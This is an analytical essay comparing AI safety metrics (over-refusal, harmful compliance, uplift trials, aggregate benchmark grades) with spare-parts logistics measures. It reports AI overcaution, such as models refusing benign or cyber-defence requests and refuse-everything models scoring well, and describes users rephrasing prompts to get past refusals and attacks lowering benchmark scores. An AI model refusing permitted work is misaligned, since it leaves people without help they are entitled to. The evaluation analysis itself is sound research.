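Fill rate and availability both serve the goal of having aircraft ready to fly, and they conflict only when money is short. Over-refusal and harmful compliance are opposite errors in deciding whether to answer a request, so making a system stricter or looser reduces one and increases the other. A system that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors, just as a larger parts budget can improve both fill rate and availability.

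An AI evaluation therefore has to separate failures to help people with legitimate needs from cases where the system helps someone do harm. Within each category, it also has to separate process measures, which count replies, from outcome measures, which count the effects of those replies on people.

| | Process measure | Possible outcome measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate needs unmet | Over-refusal rate | People still waiting for help; tasks completed safely |
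| Harm assisted | Harmful compliance rate | Severity of harm; confirmed incidents; added ability to cause harm |

Fill rate and availability both measure how well legitimate needs are met, and they can diverge for AI systems for the same reason as at an air base. A planner can raise fill rate by stocking a part that the base could have repaired in three days anyway, which does little for availability. Similarly, a provider can reduce its over-refusal rate by fixing whatever is easiest to fix, while a small group of users remains stuck for days.

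Stock models have no equivalent of assisted harm. Sherbrooke's model counts only unmet demands, so issuing a part never counts as a mistake. For an AI system, answering a request can be a mistake, and sometimes a much worse one than refusing.

### Users who try again

Palm's theorem assumes that failures arrive independently of the state of the store. This is reasonable for aircraft, because a fuel pump is no more likely to fail when the store has no spares. But people react to an AI system's refusals, and some search for a wording that the system will accept.

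Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations with OpenAI's models. Their paper, *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied people who asked for stories, many of them sexually explicit. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. For the average user, about 36% of the repeats after a refusal got past it.

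Repeats make both error rates harder to interpret. If a novelist's harmless request is refused once and succeeds a minute later, the system has refused half of her requests, but she has lost only a minute. If a harmful request is refused once and then succeeds, the refusal rate is also half, but the person has obtained everything they asked for. Counting by person or by task would avoid both problems if the provider can recognise repeated attempts, which requires looking beyond single conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues matched revised story prompts to the earlier versions they most resembled, 94.2% of the earlier versions were in a different conversation.

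Repeated attempts matter most for deliberate misuse. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals, which improves their chances, and a model that has refused a request may well refuse similar ones, which reduces them. A low harmful compliance rate on a fixed set of prompts can therefore overstate the protection against a persistent user. Fill rate does not have this problem because nobody gains by finding a part that the store lacks.

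### Users who leave

A backorder stays in the store's records until a part arrives. Sherbrooke's model ignores transfers of parts between bases because they were few and tended to be costly. By contrast, a refused user can open a rival's chatbot within seconds or give up, and in either case the provider may have no record that the need still exists. Complaints are a poor substitute for such a record. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which covers WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS, reports that users tend to give feedback on unsatisfactory answers rather than on refusals.

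Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the same two collections to estimate how often refusals drive people away. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers another that is almost identical. Comparing such cases helps separate the effect of the refusal from that of the prompt's subject. For Koala-13b, the share of users who sent another message was 21 percentage points lower after a refusal than after an answer. Most of that gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early anyway. Once Kireyev allowed for this, the estimated effect was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

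Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The effect also depends on who is using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the share by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. In a risky sample for GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

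These figures come from older models, and they don't show whether leaving was a bad outcome. Kireyev analysed prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky, so some of the people who left presumably wanted something harmful. Others may have started again in a new conversation, as the writers of story prompts often did. The estimates are better evidence that refusals change behaviour than that legitimate needs went unmet.

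### How long the delay lasts

The length of a shortage carries over well from logistics. The relation between backorders and waiting time also applies to refused users:

people waiting = wrongful refusals per hour × average delay in hours

The delay runs from the refusal until the person gets adequate help, from the same system or elsewhere. Suppose a system receives 1,000 benign requests an hour and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 20 an hour. If people get help after an average of 0.1 hours, perhaps by rephrasing, 2 people are waiting at any moment. If it takes them an average of 10 hours, perhaps because they have to find a specialist, 200 people are waiting, even though the over-refusal rate is still 2%.

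A system with a lower over-refusal rate can keep more people waiting. A filter that wrongly refuses 3% of the same requests but delays each affected person by only a minute keeps an average of half a person waiting, while one that wrongly refuses 1% and delays each affected person by ten hours keeps an average of 100 people waiting.

The delays in these examples are invented, and neither Kireyev nor Deshmukh and colleagues measured how long refused users took to get help. A provider could estimate this by linking attempts across conversations and asking a sample of refused users what they did next. It would also need a rule for people who never get help, because their delay has no end. Suppose 18 of the 20 people refused each hour succeed within six minutes, while the other two give up. If the provider counts each person who gave up as waiting for one day, about 50 people are waiting on average,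 and 48 of them have given up. If it counts them as waiting for a week, the total is about 338. Reporting the share who give up separately would be clearer.

An hour's delay also harms some people much more than others. A short delay could be serious for someone defending a real network during an attack, whereas a student might barely notice it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 requests from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition. Models refused 12.2% of them overall, ranging from 6.6% to 19.5% depending on the model. They refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent prompts without them.

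Sherbrooke's model allows for such differences with a weight called essentiality, which sets how much a backorder for one part at one base counts relative to a backorder for a standard part. A customer of an AI system could weight delays in the same way, but would have to choose the weights itself.

### Tasks completed safely

The closest AI equivalent of availability is probably the share of legitimate tasks that people complete with the system's help and without it causing harm. A system that refuses everything scores zero on this measure. If a pharmacologist finishes her analysis, the task counts as a success even if she had to rephrase a question, but if a vague answer leaves her stuck, the task counts as a failure, even if no judge would label the answer a refusal.

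Like availability, this measure depends on more than the supplier, because a task can fail if the user asks the wrong question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer. Those who could use AI models often did worse than the models did on their own. If a customer paid its provider for completed tasks, the amount would depend partly on the skill of the customer's own staff.

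### From refusing requests to judging answers

Refusals are becoming harder to count. A model can give part of an answer, whereas a store can't issue part of a radar unit, and in 2025 OpenAI changed its training to encourage partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's earlier models were trained to classify a request and then either comply fully or refuse.

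That made the models sensitive to wording. The researchers gave o3, one of the earlier models, two versions of the same technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

The newer method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. A model trained this way can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. During training, separate scoring models rate each reply for helpfulness and safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and

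reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe reply has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however useful it is. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. Safe general guidance might earn 0.6, so the model has a reason to help as far as the safety rules allow. (The scores in these examples are only illustrations.)

OpenAI tested the new method by comparing two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing GPT-5, which used it, with o3. Outside reviewers rated the replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe.

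| | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The pair of test models gives better evidence about the method than GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. It shows a large gain in helpfulness without a loss of safety. OpenAI's automated tests gave similar results overall, but their scoring somewhat favours the new method, because on a four-point scale of helpfulness a bare refusal gets 1 and a refusal with safety advice can get 2, even if the user had no interest in the advice. OpenAI also designed the method and the tests.

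A refusal count means little for a model trained this way, because it depends on how the judge classifies general guidance. The model may look as strict as before if guidance counts as a refusal, or over-refusal may seem to have almost disappeared if it counts as an answer. Neither count measures whether the guidance was enough for the person who asked.

The same difficulty arises with other models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, found that they offered an alternative or changed the subject 55% of the time, and went ahead with an alternative 39% of the time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and constructive suggestions to refusals without changing which requests are refused. A model using this method could give much more helpful replies while its refusal rate stayed the same.

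In an experiment with 480 people, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), partial answers reduced users' negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But the nine models in the study gave partial answers less often than they declined in other ways.

### How serious the harm is

A harmful compliance rate counts every harmful answer equally. Yuan and colleagues also had an AI judge grade unsafe replies as negligible, low, moderate or high in harmfulness, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the judge graded 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

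Suppose each model gave 20 unsafe replies to 1,000 harmful requests, so that both had a harmful compliance rate of 2%. If each model's unsafe replies had the same mix of severity as in the test, eight or nine of o3's would be moderately or highly harmful, compared with about three of GPT-5's.

The danger of an answer also depends on how much the model knows. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls on companies to report a model's dangerous capabilities before safeguards and its behaviour after them. In its example, which uses models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the questions right. Compliance rates alone don't show that o1 would be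 more dangerous than Gemini if the safeguards on both failed.

Severity grades still describe what a reply might lead to. Confirmed incidents are closer to the outcome that matters, but they are much harder to count than grounded aircraft. A provider may never learn what a user did with an answer. Even if investigators trace a crime to a chatbot, they have to decide whether the person would have been able to commit it without the chatbot's help.

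Serious incidents are also too rare to give much feedback. If a system contributes to one every three years on average, and incidents follow a Poisson process, it has a 72% chance (e^(−1/3)) of going a year without any. One such year is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Trials of added capability

A controlled trial can test whether people would have managed without the AI. Researchers let one group use AI models, give another group only ordinary internet access, and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is usually called uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance due to AI access. The term covers both useful and dangerous gains.

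Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

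Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial had too little statistical power to show whether AI helped, because the researchers had planned for much higher completion rates of about 19% and 40%.

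Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems. Of their 57 participants, ten alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under only one of the two conditions. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

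The two studies used many of the same models from mid-2025. Good written answers evidently did not guarantee success in the laboratory. One explanation is that laboratory work requires skills that text can't easily teach. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalyzed the laboratory trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and reported that the advice was also often wrong.

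The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at one planning step that needed only a computer. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. The 2025 result is a poor basis for reassurance about current systems, because the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and a new trial might find more uplift.

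Uplift in a trial is still only an indirect measure of actual harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which experts graded written plans for attacks with four kinds of weapon. One group of participants planned without AI, another planned with it, and a third planned without AI and then revised with its help. This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. The study confirmed material uplift for only one kind of weapon, and it did not test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

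The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of the gap between laboratory uplift and outbreak risk. Forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, but it reflects the fact that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

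Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the usual safety filters, so their trial tested what the models could contribute. Testing how well a provider's safeguards work would require another group with the filters switched on.

Such trials are also slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit companies' release schedules, and proposes running new trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

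## What a single safety score hides, and when one is still useful

An aggregate score combines several measures into one number. It makes models easy to compare, but two models with the same score can fail in opposite ways.

Suppose model X refuses 10% of benign requests and never gives a harmful answer. Model Y refuses no benign requests, but gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful ones. Each model receives a million requests, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. X wrongly refuses 99,000 benign requests, and Y gives 1,000 harmful answers.

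### Three scores for the same two models

One simple score averages a model's success rates on benign and harmful requests. If model X gets 90% on benign requests and 100% on harmful ones, and model Y gets the reverse, both score 95%.

Overall accuracy is the share of all requests that a model handles correctly. Y does far better than X on this measure, 99.9% to 90.1%, because nearly all the requests are benign.

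A cost score adds up the errors after giving each kind a price. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a harmful answer costs c, X's errors cost 99,000 and Y's cost 1,000 × c. X is therefore better if a harmful answer is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This break-even price depends on how many of the requests are harmful:

| Harmful share of requests | X's wrongful refusals | Y's harmful answers | Break-even price |
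|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 100 | 999 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |

The last row shows why the models tie on the simple average. Using that average means assuming that half of all requests are harmful and that both errors are equally bad.

An equal-weight average of the over-refusal and harmful-compliance rates also implies a trade-off between the two errors. If 1% of a million requests are harmful, one percentage point of over-refusal is 9,900 wrongful refusals and one percentage point of harmful compliance is 100 harmful answers, so equal weights treat one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 wrongful refusals. If the same provider sells the model to a school where only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the ratio rises to 999, even though nobody has decided that harmful answers matter ten times more there.

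### When one failure offsets another

Averages also let a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that any weighted average can do this, provided every measure has some weight and none has all of it. Suppose the measure that matters most has a weight of 20%. A system that scores 0% on it and 100% on everything else averages 80%, so it ranks above a system that scores 70% on everything. Changing the weights changes how large a failure the average can hide, but no set of positive weights removes the problem.

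Another problem arises when an average combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested how well 25 well-chosen questions could reproduce each of several averages of safety tests. This worked much better when models that did well on one test in the average also tended to do well on the others. The paper's example of a poor combination mixes two tests of harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign requests, without reversing any score. Reversing one score made the average more consistent. But a consistent average doesn't necessarily measure safety, because one whose components all rise with refusals would measure strictness.

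*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of benign borderline questions. Across the models it tested, those with higher safety scores tended to refuse more benign questions (rank correlation 0.84). The audit of 21 older models, however, found almost no correlation between its two error rates. Both results could hold if the newer models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from benign ones and differ mainly in strictness.

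The same study shows that an average can hide large differences between subjects. On average, models refused 16.3% of benign questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. The audit found similar differences between demographic groups. X's 10% over-refusal rate could likewise be an average of 5% for nine tenths of its users and 55% for the rest.

Scoring even a single reply can lose information. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a test which records only "refused" or "answered" cannot show whether a model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused.

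### AILuminate grades

MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association, publishes one of the best-known safety grades. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how it works. The test sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out bad responses in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of AI judges then labels each response as violating the rules or not. The grade depends mostly on a ratio:

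ratio = system's share of violating responses ÷ reference system's share

A ratio of 3 or more earns a grade of Poor, 1.5 to 3 is Fair, 0.5 to 1.5 is Good, and 0.5 or less is Very Good. To earn Excellent, a system must produce violations in no more than 0.1% of responses, regardless of how the reference system performs.

The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system's grade can therefore fall even if the system doesn't change. A chatbot with a 1% violation rate is graded Good when the reference rate is also 1%, but Fair once the reference rate improves to 0.5%.

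Because every prompt targets a hazard, a model that refused everything would get a grade of Excellent. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and it can permanently ban those who do. The rule should deter cheating, but it doesn't lower the grade of an overcautious model.

The overall grade pools the responses from all 12 categories. Suppose each category has the same number of prompts, and a chatbot gives violating responses to 6% of the self-harm prompts and to none of the others. Its overall rate is 0.5%. If the reference rate is 1% both overall and on self-harm, the chatbot would be graded Very Good overall and Poor on self-harm. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a careful buyer could find the problem.

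The grades are also less precise than they look. MLCommons chose judges that seldom miss a violation but, as a result, flag many acceptable responses. The same judges also score the reference system, which cancels much of this error, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade.

The first results, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, rated four systems Very Good and none Excellent. The safety test is still at version 1.0, according to MLCommons, which has added a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks.

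### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, scores models by the plain average of five existing tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of them, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team, consist of attempts to obtain harmful replies. XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

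The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from the October 2025 release. Newer models have since replaced the ones below, but the figures show how the average works.

| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
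| Anthropic Red Team | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, but its average of 0.84 gives little hint of this, because it did well on the other four tests.

HarmBench also carries only one fifth of the weight but accounts for about four fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, since the models barely differ on the other measures. In any average, the measure on which models vary most tends to decide the ranking. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which scores simulated conversations for their likely effects on users. Across the ten models they tested, scores for avoiding harmful behaviour spanned 38.6 percentage points, while scores for showing helpful behaviour spanned only 15.9. The models' ranking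 also changed with the choice of weights.

A model that refused everything would average about 0.69 on HELM Safety, not enough to rank first. It would score 1 on the three tests of harmful requests, about 0.44 on XSTest if every prompt there counts equally, and 0 on BBQ for failing to choose an answer. If it answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions as well as DeepSeek R1 and refused everything else, it would average 0.88, higher than both DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4.

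BBQ may not belong in a safety average. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyzed 100 models on more than 34,000 test questions and found that BBQ scores follow general reasoning ability much more closely than safety. A model can lose marks on BBQ because it misreads a complicated question. On another test, WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the benign ones with reasoning, so averaging them mixes two abilities.

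Four of the five tests are now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A Stanford laboratory's catalogue lists them as saturated in its entries *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*, which hold results for 81 models from version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety. XSTest is the only one of the five that measures wrongful refusal, so the average now reveals very little about how the leading models differ on that error.

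Models may still be easy to misuse even when their scores are saturated. HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original test wraps them in 16 kinds of attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues added one automated attack in 2024, scores fell by an average of 25.9%.

### AIR-Bench 2024

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from government regulations and company policies, sorted into 314 categories of risk. It uses 5,694 risky prompts, and its main score is the refusal rate, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct lowest, at 15%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that refusing in every category might not be ideal, because needs differ between places and uses.

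In one of their examples, a user asks a bank's AI assistant to decide whether a client with a given income and credit score should get a $50,000 loan. Regulators worry about automated decisions like this, so there is a case for refusing or at least giving a warning. But a bank that bought the system to help with loans might see a refusal as a fault.

Later results give a real example of one category outweighing the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports average scores of 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude scored higher on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) and risks to society (0.97 to 0.95), and the two tied on legal risks. GPT-5's lead came entirely from system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81. A buyer worried mainly about harmful content would have had reason to prefer Claude despite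 its lower average.

### How X and Y would score

Researchers sometimes use the equal-weight average directly. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging several models into one, first measured safety only by refusals of harmful prompts. It then added a "balanced" score, which averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts not refused. The table compares this score with the three public ones, assuming that X and Y have the same error rates on every test, that Y refuses the harmful requests it doesn't answer, and that both get the maximum score on BBQ.

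| Score | Model X | Model Y | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, with a 3% reference | Excellent | Poor | Excellent |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| HELM Safety | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| *SLIM*'s balanced score | 95 | 95 | 50 |

All the public scores favour X, and two of them leave out its 99,000 wrongful refusals. Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of hazards alone, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measure of whether the model is fit for use.

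*SLIM* shows how much a ranking depends on the safety score by comparing the overall rankings of 11 merging methods with and without safety. For merged Llama models, its own method fell from first to third without safety.

### The case for one number

A buyer has to decide whether to buy a system, and a regulator whether to permit it. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's top grade for yes-or-no questions like these from people without technical training. If these people are given 40 separate measures, they will still weigh one against another, perhaps by looking at whichever number they noticed first.

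Many numbers also make it easy for a seller to quote only the flattering ones. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that developers reported a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of safety tests. They cite a survey that found developers had used only 12 of 102 published safety tests on the leading models as of March 2024. Sellers have less room to choose when someone else applies a fixed formula to every model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let readers trace their overall scores back to the underlying measures and conversations.

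An aggregate score also ranks two models correctly when one is better on every measure, because any average with positive weights will put that model first. The choice of weights can change the ranking when each model is better on some measures, as with X and Y.

Expected backorders in logistics are an example of a total that works well. Brooks and colleagues can add them up across hundreds of different parts because they count every backorder in the same unit, one missing part. The total is an imperfect guide to how many aircraft are grounded, but if every part is essential, nobody has to decide how many fuel pumps are worth one radar unit.

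### Do refusals and harms share a unit?

Wrongful refusals and harmful answers have no such obvious unit. A wrongful refusal mostly wastes the user's time, while a harmful answer may hurt someone who has never used the system. Harmful answers also range in severity from a crude insult to help with a weapon.

In a narrow setting, the two errors sometimes lead to the same kind of loss. A company that uses AI to defend its network could suffer a break-in because the model refused to analyse malicious code, or because it helped an attacker write some. The company could in principle measure both errors in expected break-ins, if it had good estimates of how often each error leads to one. Likewise, a health service could count injuries from bad advice and from advice the model failed to give.

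For a general-purpose chatbot, money is the usual candidate for a common unit. An economist could put a price on an hour of a user's time and on an injury to a stranger. But people disagree about the price of the injury, and calculating a total would not settle that disagreement. A total in dollars would also treat small losses to thousands of users as equivalent to a large loss to someone else.

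### RAND's warning about prices

Planners at an air base face a similar problem even though they can count both of their quantities exactly. They want few grounded aircraft and low spending on parts. One approach is to set a price, p, for each grounded aircraft and choose the stock that minimises

total cost = cost of spare parts + p × average number of grounded aircraft

Brooks and colleagues advised against this in 1969 because the result is too sensitive to the assumed price. The table shows this with their figures for the F-101 fighter. For each of three prices, it gives the budget with the lowest total cost among the ten they tried.

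| Price of a grounded aircraft | Best budget | Aircraft grounded |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | $750,000 | 6.03 |
| $0.9 million | $1,000,000 | 5.73 |
| $1.0 million | $1,500,000 | 5.22 |

Raising the price a planner will pay to get one more aircraft flying by a quarter doubles the budget, because the number of grounded aircraft falls almost in a straight line as spending rises. Between $750,000 and $1.5 million, the cost is a steady $0.9 million or so per additional aircraft, so a small change in the planner's price around that figure determines whether they stop early or keep buying. Brooks and colleagues were also wary because their predictions of grounded aircraft were probably inaccurate, for instance if the parts list was incomplete.

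The sensitivity matters little by the formula's own standard. If the true price is $1 million, choosing the $750,000 budget instead of the $1.5 million one raises the total cost by only $60,000, or less than 1%. But few commanders would regard the two budgets as interchangeable, and a formula that barely distinguishes them is a poor guide to choosing between them.

Their remedy was to set a limit on one quantity and optimise the other, so that no one has to decide what a grounded aircraft is worth. A planner can set a budget and minimise grounded aircraft, or set a required level of performance and minimise spending.

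The choice between X and Y is even more abrupt. A customer who thinks a harmful answer is 90 times as bad as a wrongful refusal should choose Y, and one who thinks it is 110 times as bad should choose X. Few people could justify choosing one of these figures over the other. The change is more gradual if the provider can adjust a model's strictness. In the earlier threshold model, with a separation of 4 and 1% harmful requests, if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, both error rates are 2.3% at the best setting. If it is 990 times as bad, the best setting has 7.7% over-refusal and 0.5% harmful compliance. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much worse a harmful answer is, so the choice of setting would remain unsettled.

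### Limits instead of weights

Suppose a customer applies RAND's remedy and accepts a harmful compliance rate of at most 1%. The customer rejects Y, however few benign requests it refuses, and chooses the remaining model with the lowest over-refusal rate. This is X if no other model remains, but the customer would choose a model Z with 3% over-refusal and 0.5% harmful compliance over X.

A customer who worries mainly about unanswered questions could instead limit over-refusal to 5%, which excludes X, and then look for the lowest harmful compliance rate among the remaining models. If a customer sets both limits and only X and Y are on offer, neither model qualifies. An average of 95% for each model would have concealed this.

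The paper on financial documents similarly concludes that a score may rank systems once they have met the requirements but should not decide whether they meet them. An average would then be reasonable for choosing among models that all satisfy the limits, because it could no longer hide a failure to meet one.

A limit is also a value judgment. Somebody has to choose 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, and the choice implies a price whether or not anyone states it. In stock planning, the price is explicit. To find a good plan for a given budget, Brooks and colleagues vary the price put on a grounded aircraft until the plan's cost matches the budget. In the F-101 figures, a planner who sets a budget of $1 million is behaving as if a grounded aircraft cost about $0.9 million.

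A limit can even imply a trade-off that nobody would accept. Imagine a model that never refuses a benign request and gives harmful answers to 1.1% of harmful requests. It narrowly fails the 1% limit, so a customer whose only other option is X has to take X. The limit then prevents 110 harmful answers per million requests but causes 99,000 wrongful refusals, or 900 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be right if the harmful answers help with weapons, but it would be hard to justify if they are crude jokes.

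Limits still have a practical advantage over weights, because people can discuss them in terms of things that happen. A hospital manager can question a limit such as "no more than 100 harmful answers in a million requests", and an auditor can try to check it. A weight such as "one harmful answer equals 99 refusals" is much harder to judge, and it may go unstated when it is built into an average. A customer can also work out the trade-off between refusals and harmful answers that a proposed limit implies, as in the example of the 900 refusals, and reconsider the limit if the result looks absurd.

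## Setting targets for a deployed AI system

A limit such as "no more than 100 harmful answers in a million requests" can bind a provider only if both sides can tell whether the provider has kept to it. The history of fill rate and the F-35 contracts suggests six tests that a measure should pass before anyone ties money to it.

### Six tests for a measure

A target metric should be defined clearly enough that two people with the same records would calculate the same number. Its denominator should be known, because 50 wrongful refusals mean little without the number of benign requests. The customer should be able to measure it in live use instead of relying on the provider's figures. The party held to the target should control most of what affects the metric. The metric should be hard to improve without improving the service, and it should have some link to an outcome the customer or the public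 cares about.

| Measure | Clear definition | Known denominator | Visible in live use | Provider's control | Hard to game | Link to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Mostly | Weak |
| Over-refusal rate | Disputed for dual-use requests | By sampling | Partly | High | Only if paired with harmful compliance | Moderate |
| Harmful compliance rate | Disputed for hedged answers | Poorly, as harmful requests are rare and disguised | Poorly | Moderate | Not on a fixed test set | Moderate |
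| Severe incidents | Yes, above a stated level of harm | A count needs none | Often not | Shared | No, if reporting costs money | Strong |
| Time to correct a fault | Yes, if the start and end are fixed | Confirmed faults | Yes | High | Only with a retest | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, but they show why uptime is so common in contracts. It passes almost every test except the last, the link to outcomes. Severe incidents have the strongest link to outcomes but some of the worst visibility.

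Time to correct a fault is a good measure that gets little attention. It could run from when the provider receives a report of a fault it can reproduce to when the system passes a retest. The retest should include harmless requests on the same subject, because a provider could otherwise pass it by blocking the subject entirely. Response time was also one of the few things clearly under Lockheed Martin's control, but the Pentagon left it out of the 2024 F-35 contract.

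### Error budgets

Engineers who run online services call their targets service-level objectives (SLOs). Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring good events as a share of all events. The error budget is the share of events that can fail without missing the target. With a target of 99.9%, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks can fail 3,000 of them, and one outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget. If the target is a share of time instead, 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days.

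A target of 100% would leave no error budget, and Google advises against it. Each further improvement in reliability costs more and benefits customers less. Because changes cause most outages, a team that was allowed no failures could never update its service. With an error budget, the team can take some risks and knows when to stop. This works only if someone in the organisation is responsible for the target and has the authority to put reliability ahead of new features.

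Wrongful refusals suit this approach fairly well. They are common enough to count, most do the user little harm, and tolerating a few lets the provider use a stricter filter. If a service receives a million benign requests a month and the limit is 1%, the budget is 10,000 wrongful refusals. A filter update that causes 6,000 in its first week is plainly too strict, and the provider can find this out without waiting for complaints.

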